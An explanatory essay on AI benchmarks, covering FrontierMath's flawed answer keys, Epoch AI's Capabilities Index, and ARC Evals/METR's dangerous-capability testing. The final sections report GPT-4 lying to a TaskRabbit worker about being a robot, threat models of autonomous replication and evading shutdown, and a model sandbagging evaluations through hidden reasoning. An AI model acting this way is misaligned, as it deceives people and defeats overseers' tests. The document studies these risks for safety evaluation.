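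A wrong official answer lowers the highest possible score, because the program marks correct solutions as failures. As a result of the audit, 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were changed or removed. In the extreme case, if all 19 had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored only 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would have been about three-fifths of the achievable score. Some of the errors may have been harmless, however.

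The same ceiling may explain part of an earlier finding. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 100 runs by various models in October 2025 and counted the problems that any of them had ever solved. Additional attempts added few new solutions. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that had not been solved in another run. ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had. If about a third of the problems contained fatal errors, the 70 percent limit was close to the largest share that any solver could have got right, and many of the unsolved problems may have been flawed rather than too hard for the models of the time.

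In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the revised Tier 4, which corresponds to solving 40 of the tier's 41 remaining private problems. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated after 14 months.

Every problem in the tier now has at least one correct AI answer, counting all attempts by all models. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was quite close to his own. On this problem, at least, Astra had done the mathematics he intended, which a test that checks only final answers could not have shown.

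### Problems without a known answer

Epoch AI had started on a successor before AI models beat Tier 4. In January 2026 it released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. Despite the shared name, it is a separate benchmark from Tiers 1–4, for which mathematicians submitted problems they already knew the answers to.

The group said its reason was that AI systems had begun to solve previously unsolved problems, but it was hard to tell what this meant. In its *FrontierMath* announcement of the pilot, Epoch AI asked whether the solved problems had been significant and how hard people had tried to solve them before. A list chosen in advance makes it possible to count the important problems AI has failed to solve as well as those it has solved.

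Such a test can work without an answer key because some objects are extremely hard to find but easy to check. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are 2⁴⁴⁶²²⁴ ways to fill the grid, so trying them all is hopeless. To check a proposed grid, a program compares each of the 222,778 pairs of rows. This takes about 149 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

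Epoch AI writes a checking program, called a verifier, for every problem and tests it on variants of the problem with known solutions. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence in place of a proof. For example, mathematicians believe that nobody could factor certain very large numbers within a set time without a general breakthrough. A system that does so has almost certainly found something interesting, even though a few examples don't prove a general result.

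An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, judges how much a solution would matter on a scale of four levels. The lowest level, "moderately interesting", requires that a problem be at least ten years old and that at least two independent teams have worked on it. The highest, "breakthrough", is for results that the typical mathematician would want to hear about even if they came from a distant field.

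Verifiers restrict what the benchmark can include, because a program can check that an object has the required properties but not that no such object exists. The collection therefore leans towards combinatorics and number theory, where solutions are often concrete objects. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI may be unusually good at this kind of problem. Some of the problems probably have no solution that a verifier could accept. Epoch AI's rough guess is at least 10% of them and, it hopes, fewer than 40%.

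By the end of July 2026 the collection had 50 problems. Epoch AI tests major new models on each problem four times, with web search, Python and a command line. It doesn't publish a percentage for each model, because it retires a problem once someone has solved it.

The funding also differs from that of Tiers 1–4. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, supported the work, and Epoch AI owns all the problems. Epoch AI sells access to the verifiers to anyone, though OpenAI is the only buyer so far. A verifier contains no solution that a model could memorise, but a buyer can use it to check an unlimited number of attempts.

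Another FrontierMath collection, launched in September 2026, needs no special verifiers. Its 68 problems were posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, where a program can check every step. Epoch AI can therefore score full proofs, including proofs that something doesn't exist. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports first results much lower than those on Tier 4. Each model had one attempt per problem and could spend up to $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none.

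Progress was faster outside that protocol. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, with or without AI help. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month, which contained more than 700 proofs.

A log on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for Open Problems lists additions, removals and solutions but doesn't total them. Together with other reports, it points to at least five solved problems, two of which Epoch AI has since dropped. In March, Epoch AI removed one that an AI system had solved, because it decided that no solution to the problem would be worth publishing. The other was the first problem that Epoch AI celebrated as solved by AI. It was a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*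 reported that Brian planned to write up the solution for publication, but in July Epoch AI decided that the problem had not been notable enough.

The other three solutions came in the summer of 2026. In late July, David Turturean, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro, produced a proof about the 2-adic absolute Galois group. On 12 August, Epoch AI marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had announced the matrix on X, along with others that filled all the remaining gaps up to order 2,000. *New Hadamard matrices* (Nechita, 2026) recounts that Alpöge described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the solution.

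A day earlier, Epoch AI had credited humans with solving a problem about the Mathieu group M23, a famous object in the theory of symmetry. AI had contributed to the solution, and one of its authors said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning. At the time, Epoch AI counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI, so it could still credit humans with a solution they probably would not have found without AI.

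On 16 September, Epoch AI therefore added a third label, "human + AI", for problems where AI was essential but did not work alone, and applied it to several earlier solutions. It suggests that anyone who needs only two categories, human and AI, count these as AI solutions.

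## Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub and Capabilities Index

FrontierMath tests only mathematics, so its scores are little help in judging which model writes the best software or knows the most science. In late 2024, around the time FrontierMath appeared, Epoch AI opened its Benchmarking Hub, a public website with models' scores on many tests. It launched a rebuilt version in early 2025, and the hub's front page was the group's most visited page that year, according to Epoch AI (2026).

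Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself and takes other scores from leaderboards, where possible those kept by the test's creators. For many older tests, it relies on scores that AI companies report for their own models. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks from the hub that are used to calculate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has scores for 264 models.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
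|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified, MirrorCode |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | ARC-AGI, Humanity's Last Exam, METR's time horizon |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, WinoGrande |

FrontierMath accounts for four of the 13 entries in the first row because the list separates the old and corrected versions of both Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4.

Epoch AI began with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and MATH Level 5, the hardest part of the MATH competition set. Both were easy to run, widely used and not yet saturated. As models approached full marks on MATH Level 5, Epoch AI added a harder mock competition exam. It also added SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real problems that users reported in software projects. Epoch AI leaves others to run the tests that would be too expensive, and among these it favours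 the ones that resemble economically valuable work.

### Rerunning tests that developers have already reported

When Anthropic released a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, it reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take 3 points. The gap is too large to be luck. Epoch AI attributed it to differences in the set-up but could not identify which ones, because testers often don't publish their prompts or the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary.

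Small details of this kind can outweigh differences in ability. GPQA Diamond has four options per question, so random guessing earns 25%. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs. It often failed to give its answer in the required format, and the grading program gives no credit for such answers, even correct ones. A gap between one company's 65% and another's 60% may therefore come from differences in their prompts.

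Epoch AI uses the same documented set-up for every model, which removes much of this problem. For most of its tests it also publishes the full record of each run, behind a check that keeps out the bots that collect training data. (FrontierMath is mostly an exception.)

The other reason Epoch AI reruns benchmarks is that a company can publish the results that make its model look good and leave out the rest. Epoch AI publishes its own results however they turn out, and outside leaderboards usually do the same. But Epoch AI produces the scores for fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks in the index, so it depends heavily on other people's testing.

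### Why no single test is enough

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short a time to show whether progress is speeding up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) points out that OpenAI's GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, while o1 and o3 would both score nearly full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

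The paper's solution was to join many tests into one long scale. Its lead author, Anson Ho, had also led the 2024 study of algorithmic progress. Two of the five authors worked at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Epoch AI released the ECI in October 2025, shortly before the paper came out. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as an independent product to which the group has full rights, unlike FrontierMath's core problems. Google still has an interest in how such an index ranks its models, but the code is public, so anyone can rerun it.

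### How the index works

The method comes from item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat papers of different difficulty. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve like those that link scores to training compute. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point.

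Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

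ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability well, but over a much shorter range of ability than WeirdML. The best models have recently improved by 14 points a year on the index. At that pace, they would take about 11 months to pass through the middle of ARC-AGI's score range and two and a half years to pass through the middle of WeirdML's.

To go from a score back to a capability, the formula is turned round:

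capability = difficulty + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ slope.

Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and model B only a hard one. Nobody can compare their scores directly, but two other models have taken both tests.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shared model | 88% | 50% | 150 |
| Second shared model | 73% | 12% | 140 |
| Model A | 62% | Not taken | 135 |
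| Model B | Not taken | 27% | 145 |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researcher has to choose them. Here the easy test gets a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1, and the scores determine all the other values.

1. The first shared model scored 88% on the easy test. Since ln(0.88 ÷ 0.12) is about 2, its capability is 130 + 2 ÷ 0.1 = 150.
2. It scored 50% on the hard test, so the hard test's difficulty must also be 150.
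3. The second shared model's 73% on the easy test gives it a capability of 140, which is 10 points below the hard test's difficulty. It scored 12% there, and ln(0.12 ÷ 0.88) is about −2, so the hard test's slope is −2 ÷ −10 = 0.2.
4. Model A's capability is 130 + 0.49 ÷ 0.1, or about 135. Model B's is 150 − 0.99 ÷ 0.2, or about 145.

Model B comes out ten points ahead, although its score was 35 percentage points lower.

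Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible pairs. Real scores don't fit together exactly, so a computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to all of them, which took a few seconds. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130, just as 15°C is not 50% hotter than 10°C.

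Before the fit, Epoch AI adjusts some of the scores. It rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and it corrects for known mistakes in benchmarks. For example, it estimates that 40% of the original FrontierMath Tier 4 was faulty, so it treats a score of 30% on that version as 50%. When a model has several scores on one test, such as at different levels of reasoning effort, Epoch AI uses the highest. The index therefore reflects models' best performance, which may be better than what an ordinary user gets.

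On 4 November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry introduced a new way to fit the index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. It keeps the same S-curve but uses Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each capability as well as a best guess. A model now qualifies only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends of the curve contain little information.

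### What one number leaves out

The method assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that, for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81% of the variation on average. However, several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on the software test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

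Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its general score suggests. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these indices to compare the long-run pace of progress in different fields, because the method makes them all rise at the same overall rate as the general index.

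Companies might also train their models to do well on well-known tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by estimating capabilities separately from recent benchmarks that major developers had reported and from those that none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress and not a statistically significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, although a comparison of 9 benchmarks with 10 could easily miss a real effect. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the gap between those models and the best closed ones look smaller than it is.

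### What the index shows

The table lists some models that had the highest score when they came out, using Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, before the change of method.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
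| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-4 kept the top score for nearly a year, and fourteen months after its release the best model was less than three points ahead. Over the next seven months, the top score rose by about 14 points. The scores' ranges are wide enough that models with similar scores often can't be ranked with confidence. For example, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026, and its range overlaps almost completely with that of Claude Fable 5.

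To test whether progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the best scores and used a program to find where the lines should meet, which was April 2024. The best models gained 0.35 units a year on the paper's scale before then and 0.69 afterwards, or 1.95 times as much. This was just short of the factor of two they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

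They had also tested the procedure on synthetic data. It found a true doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a speed-up in 38% of cases where there was none, so the April 2024 result is weak evidence on its own. In a later analysis, Epoch AI extended the data back to December 2021 and got a similar answer, about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year after. It cautioned that estimates for models from before 2023 were very uncertain.

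Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) was a more careful attempt. It tested eight shapes of progress, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. For each shape, the researchers fitted the early data, predicted the next six months, and then repeated this with one more model included. They did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, a separate index of mathematics questions, and WeirdML.

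On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains unclear. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI suggested that this test, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, is unlike the tasks that companies have recently trained their models on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

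The three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models on huge numbers of problems without human graders. Epoch AI warned that models may not have improved as quickly at tasks that can't be checked this way.

The September trend for reasoning models was 14 points a year. Extending it to 9 November, when Claude Fable 5.2 was released, gives an expected record of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored 174, the top of that range. But Epoch AI had changed its method five days earlier, so the new fit may explain part of the difference.

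The index also connects to Epoch AI's older work on training compute. Ho and colleagues assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b represents the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta had trained several sizes in the same way, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year.

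This is more than twice the rate in Ho's 2024 study, which works out to a factor of 2.7 a year, but it is very uncertain. Plausible values ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50, depending on the model family. Data on compute and capability can be combined in this way, but the result rests on only twelve Llama models.

### Does a point always mean the same thing?

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that scales like the ECI can show which model is better but not by how much. A thermometer is useful because each degree represents roughly the same amount of heat. Epoch AI makes a similar claim for its index, saying that a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replied that the equal steps come from the S-curve Epoch AI chose, which the scores themselves don't require.

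If a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two steps are equal gains in capability on a logistic curve. If scores instead rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 100%, the second gain is only about two-thirds of the first. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes. The logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%, so their data give no reason to prefer either one.

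Lewis accepted that changing one curve for another mostly affects the details. He worried more about the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, and it is hard to see why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should. Without that assumption, someone could stretch the upper part of the scale as much as they liked, bend the curves of the harder benchmarks to match, and predict exactly the same scores. A straight line of progress could then become an exponential one.

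When Ho and colleagues included older models, the index put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at 1.0, although many users had felt that the first was the bigger leap. The paper offers possible explanations, including that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second change feel gradual. If Lewis is right, though, the scores can't show which step was larger.

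Still, many uses of the index require only that it rank models correctly. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and the first Chinese model to pass that score in Epoch AI's data was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, in April 2026. Stretching the scale would not change this eight-month lag, although GLM-5.1's score is itself uncertain. Nor would it change estimates of how much less compute a later model needed to match an earlier one.

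METR's time horizon can help show how large a step each point on the index represents. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon to estimate how capability relates to the logarithm of the horizon, then checked the relation on the remaining models. It explained 85% of the variation. When the index came out, Epoch AI found that a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. So a point corresponds to something outside the benchmark scores, at least for software tasks. This check would be less convincing today, because Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizon to the benchmarks that make up the index.

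The yardstick also can't show whether every doubling of the time horizon is the same gain in ability, and it leaves some doubt about the finding that progress sped up in 2024. From that year, benchmark makers released many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to train models for those skills. Lewis calculated that benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about one and a half times as steep as older ones. If the newer tests favour what reasoning models do best, some of the speed-up comes from the change of tests. METR's tasks may have a similar break between easy and hard collections, in which case both measures could be distorted in the same way.

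WeirdML, which is a single test throughout, showed no acceleration, but it has too little early data to settle the question. Lewis guessed that the speed-up would still appear with a different choice of curve, and would shrink only a little if Epoch AI scored each model solely on tests older than the model. That second check would be worth running. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but not to put much weight on the factor of two.

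Even a perfect scale would measure how well models do on benchmarks, which is not quite the same as how well they would do a job. In November 2026, Epoch AI's Kelly Hong tested six models on real tasks from the group's own work. Epoch AI reported that none of them, including the index's top two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard it expects of an employee.

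## ARC Evals' tests for dangerous capabilities

Epoch AI's index ranks models but doesn't show when a model becomes dangerous. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, set out to find that point. She had worked on AI safety at DeepMind and OpenAI, and left OpenAI in summer 2022 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). There, she and ARC's head, Paul Christiano, considered what a careful AI company should check before it builds a more powerful model. The project grew into a team, ARC Evals, that worked largely apart from the rest of ARC. METR calls this an incubation period. It ended when the team became a separate nonprofit in December 2023.

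In *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a draft set of slides for a talk, Barnes (2023) explained that the team planned to learn to judge whether a model could cause an existential catastrophe, starting with one ability, autonomous replication. A model with this ability could keep running on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Barnes chose it partly because humans can't copy themselves, and partly because most other routes to disaster require the same core skills, such as planning ahead, using computers and getting people to help. She acknowledged that the test would miss some dangers, including a model useful only for narrow scientific misuse.

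In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Christiano and researchers from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test what harm a model could do, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to do harm. ARC Evals concentrated on capability. Barnes explained in a June 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, that alignment was not yet good enough to contribute significantly to keeping models safe.

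### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

Staff connected a model to a program that repeatedly prompted it for its next action. The model could run code on a remote server, control a browser and reason in writing. According to ARC Evals, staff carried out an action if it was safe and legal, and otherwise simulated the result. If the model sent an email, for example, they diverted it to a researcher, who wrote a reply.

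In one early test, staff asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, to change its own agent program so that the program would report how many tokens it had left. The model understood the basic idea and could do many small jobs on the command line. But it broke the code, didn't check it, and shut down the running program before starting the new one.

OpenAI then invited the team to test GPT-4 before its release, and Anthropic gave the team early access to Claude. ARC published an account of both tests on 17 March 2023, according to METR's *Research* page. The team had only early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them (train them further on examples of a particular task). Staff therefore tried to correct by hand any weakness they thought fine-tuning or better tools would soon remove. For example, GPT-4 had no good way to browse the web, so a person acted as its browser and followed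 commands such as "click on this". Staff sometimes picked the best of several actions the model suggested, or corrected its mistakes. If the model failed even with this help, they could be more confident that it would fail on its own.

The best-known episode involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 could not solve it and hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and said it had a vision impairment. The episode was weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because staff had hinted to the model that the worker might be useful, and Barnes later said they had been "messing around" and didn't consider it significant.

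She was more struck by how quickly GPT-4 understood the complicated set-up it was working in. It was worse at using its knowledge. In a phishing test, where the aim is to trick someone into giving up a password, it knew all the steps but would send the link before it had built the website.

ARC Evals reported that even the most capable public models did not seem able to take fairly basic steps towards replication, but Barnes said in June that models could already do "a bunch of the basic components". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, and without a scale for partial success, nobody could tell how close the models were to replication.

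### The 2023 report

The team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), was more systematic. The team built four simple agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude and tested them on 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. They broadened the capability they were testing for to "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), which also requires an agent to cope with new problems it meets in the real world.

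The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones. In a post about the results, *ARC Evals new report*, the team judged it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could get close to ARA without fine-tuning. It was less confident about what AI companies could do, and expected that a company's fine-tuning could make the agents considerably better at ARA tasks, even if the fine-tuning had another purpose.

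Kinniment and colleagues also warned that their results did not rule out ARA in the next generation of models, such as one with a hundred times the effective compute. If, as Epoch AI estimates, training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms add another factor of 2.7, effective compute grows about 13.5-fold a year and increases a hundredfold in about 21 months. The report's assurance would therefore soon be out of date unless someone repeated the tests.

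### From a feared harm to a test

In July 2024, Barnes explained METR's method to the podcaster Daniel Filan in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. METR begins with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how something very bad might happen. Staff then work out what the AI would have to do and turn those activities into tasks they can run repeatedly.

To replicate itself, an AI would need, among other things, to find computers powerful enough to run a large model. If governments were trying to prevent this, it might have to rent servers from criminals. METR can't let a model deal with real criminals, so it has to design a less realistic substitute. The most realistic test might be a project that lasts several weeks and costs thousands or tens of thousands of dollars in computing. That is too slow and expensive to repeat often, so staff also want a larger number of shorter tasks. Ideally,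 they would find the few decisions that make the project hard and test those with a simple set of questions.

Any step in this chain can go wrong. The threat model may leave out an easier route to the same harm, or the short tasks may leave out what makes the real activity difficult. But the chain lets METR explain why a result matters. Most benchmarks start from an abstract skill or from questions that are easy to collect, and Barnes thought this tended to select for things that are easy for models. Human exams have a related weakness, because a model may have a very different mix of strengths from a person. A medical exam is a fairly good guide to how well a person will do as a doctor, but a much poorer guide for a model.

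Barnes also wanted the development tasks to differ from the test tasks about as much as the test tasks differ from real situations. If an agent's performance carried over from the development tasks to the test tasks, that would be some reason to expect it to carry over to real situations too.

### What a pass was meant to trigger

ARC Evals wanted companies to agree in advance on what they would do if a model passed its tests. In 2023 it suggested that a model capable of replication should have strong protection against theft, close monitoring, and good evidence that it behaves as its developers intend. While a model still failed, the company could make the simple safety argument that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe because it couldn't survive on its own.

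The checks were also supposed to begin before a company trained a larger model. Barnes proposed that developers scale up models more capable than GPT-4 only if tests showed the models were below the replication threshold, or if the developer could give another convincing safety argument. Even then, she proposed that developers scale up in fairly small steps and test at each one.

Barnes, Christiano and their colleague Hjalmar Wijk had been thinking since late 2022 about what companies should commit to. They considered a common standard that would match particular test results to particular safeguards. But companies differed so much that it would have needed a long list of exceptions or been far stricter than necessary. Google, for instance, already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, whereas OpenAI would have had to build up that kind of security.

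The team settled on responsible scaling policies, in which each company states for itself which results would make it add safeguards or stop scaling. Anthropic published the first one in 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies, and at an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, more companies promised to write their own. Barnes liked Anthropic's clear commitments. She had the impression that OpenAI, in the security section of its policy, promised good security but didn't promise to stop if the security fell short.

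Anthropic's policy tied a commitment directly to test scores. It defined early signs of autonomous self-replication as a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. Read literally, this meant that a model scoring below 50% did not have the ability, even if it scored badly because the testers had used the wrong prompts. A safer wording would treat the score as one piece of evidence about the ability.

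METR could not enforce any of this. It worked with companies under confidentiality agreements and needed their permission to publish what it found. Barnes called the early tests research collaborations and told Filan that nobody should think METR was checking that companies were behaving safely. A pass would lead to safeguards only if the company chose to run a proper test and then kept its promise.

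### Poor set-ups, short warnings and noisy scores

A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its ability. It can seem much less capable if testers use a different text format from the one in its training. Barnes described how a task can work on a researcher's laptop but fail when the model attempts it from a data centre, because a website takes the model for a bot and blocks it. People can be unlucky with these tasks too. An Anthropic engineer scored nothing on one of METR's research tasks after spending all the available time on an ambitious idea that didn't work.

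Results from after GPT-4's release suggest that the early tests didn't miss much. Before the release, the team forecast how quickly the public would find abilities the team had overlooked, and the public found fewer than forecast. Staff also seem to have judged some of the model's weaknesses correctly. The early GPT-4 often referred to text that wasn't there, and staff corrected these errors by hand because they expected developers to fix the problem. Later models mostly stopped making them. However, METR cautioned in a 2024 guide that it might be overestimating how much scores rise with better prompts, tools and training, because the difficulty of its tasks might suit the best GPT-4 agents too well.

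A capable model might also fail on purpose. In 2024 Barnes considered this implausible for current models, since they could do little complicated reasoning without writing it down. Reasoning models made her less comfortable. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and hosts a podcast, she said a model might produce 20,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before it answers, during which it could recognise a METR test and decide to do a mediocre job. She didn't think this was likely. But a dangerous model that did this would get the same score as a weak one, so the test would miss the danger.

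Pass-or-fail results also give no warning, because a model that narrowly fails gets the same result as one that is nowhere near passing. If a company learns only after training that its model has crossed a red line, it already has a model that thieves can steal and employees will want to use. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that it is better to decide whether to go ahead before training begins, when a company can look at how close its existing models are to each threshold and whether its safeguards will be ready. To do that, the company needs an estimate of how far those models are from each threshold.

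Testers can get some warning by setting the threshold below the level they fear, or by helping the model. If it succeeds only with hints, it is presumably getting close to succeeding without them. But testers still have to know how long that gap will take to close. Barnes thought that even an alarm with no advance warning would be valuable, since the harm might not follow immediately.

With few tasks, chance has a large effect on the score. Suppose an agent would succeed at half of all the tasks that matter, and testers give it 12 of them, once each. If the results are independent, it will usually pass between three and nine, or 25% to 75%. An agent with a true success rate of 60% would score below 50% about one time in six, so it could stay under a red line like Anthropic's by luck. The problem is worse when tasks share an obstacle. If half of them require web browsing and the agent's browser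 is poor, the agent will fail all of those, and testers will learn little about its other abilities from them.

Running an agent several times on the same task reduces the effect of chance on its result for that task, but testers need more tasks to reduce the effect of which ones they happened to choose. In December 2023, METR offered to pay for new tasks. Good tasks were expensive because someone had to write each one, check that it worked and have people try it. Barnes had argued in her slides that a company spending $100 million on training a model should spend more than 1% of that, or $1 million, on evaluation.

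### The move to AI research and development

In May 2024, METR advertised for engineers to work on a new project testing models' ability to do AI research and development (R&D). By July, Barnes was saying that METR was thinking a lot about AI R&D. The tests would measure whether a model could do what an engineer at a top AI company does in a day or a few days.

Barnes's reason for focusing on replication had always been timing. A model that can gather resources and can't easily be shut down could do serious damage with less skill, and so earlier, than one under tight control. Showing that a model couldn't replicate would therefore rule out many other dangers at once. She did not think most of the risk came from rogue AIs that copied themselves.

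AI R&D has a similar advantage. A model that greatly speeds up AI research could soon lead to models with any of the other dangerous abilities, leaving little time to test for each. A thief could also steal the model from a company with poor security and use it to make the same progress. Barnes also connected the two concerns through the limits of testing. Testers can say that a model is unable to design a bioweapon only if they have tried harder to draw out that ability than the model could on its own. Once a model can improve itself, or acquire far more money and computing power than the testers had, their result is no longer reliable.

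Filan suggested a practical advantage as well. A good test for biological weapons capabilities needs experts in both biology and machine learning, but for AI R&D, the machine learning experts are also the subject experts. Barnes agreed that this helped but said she hadn't thought of it, so it probably wasn't why METR made the change.

Replication alone might not lead to disaster. An escaped AI would have far less computing power than the leading companies and would have to hide from people who wanted to shut it down. It might still be hard to eliminate, since some suppliers rent out powerful chips with few identity checks and its copies could form many independent groups. But to do great harm, it would probably need other abilities, such as expert hacking. A model inside an AI company, by contrast, might have plenty of computing power and permission to use it.

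METR continued its earlier work. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes a single line of research on both autonomous capabilities and the automation of AI R&D. The automation of AI R&D has since been reviewed separately, and in May 2026 METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate R&D.

### Did the new concern require a trend line?

METR's main concern shifted from replication, which sounds like a yes-or-no question, to acceleration, which is about speed. That shift doesn't explain very well why METR began measuring trends. In August 2023, while replication was still the main concern, *ARC Evals new report* already proposed looking for tasks where performance improves continuously and extrapolating progress over time from a larger collection of tasks.

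The first plans for AI R&D tests included a threshold. One proposed red line was that a model could improve an AI system's efficiency as much as a top engineer could in a day. METR's later RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, also compared models with human experts.

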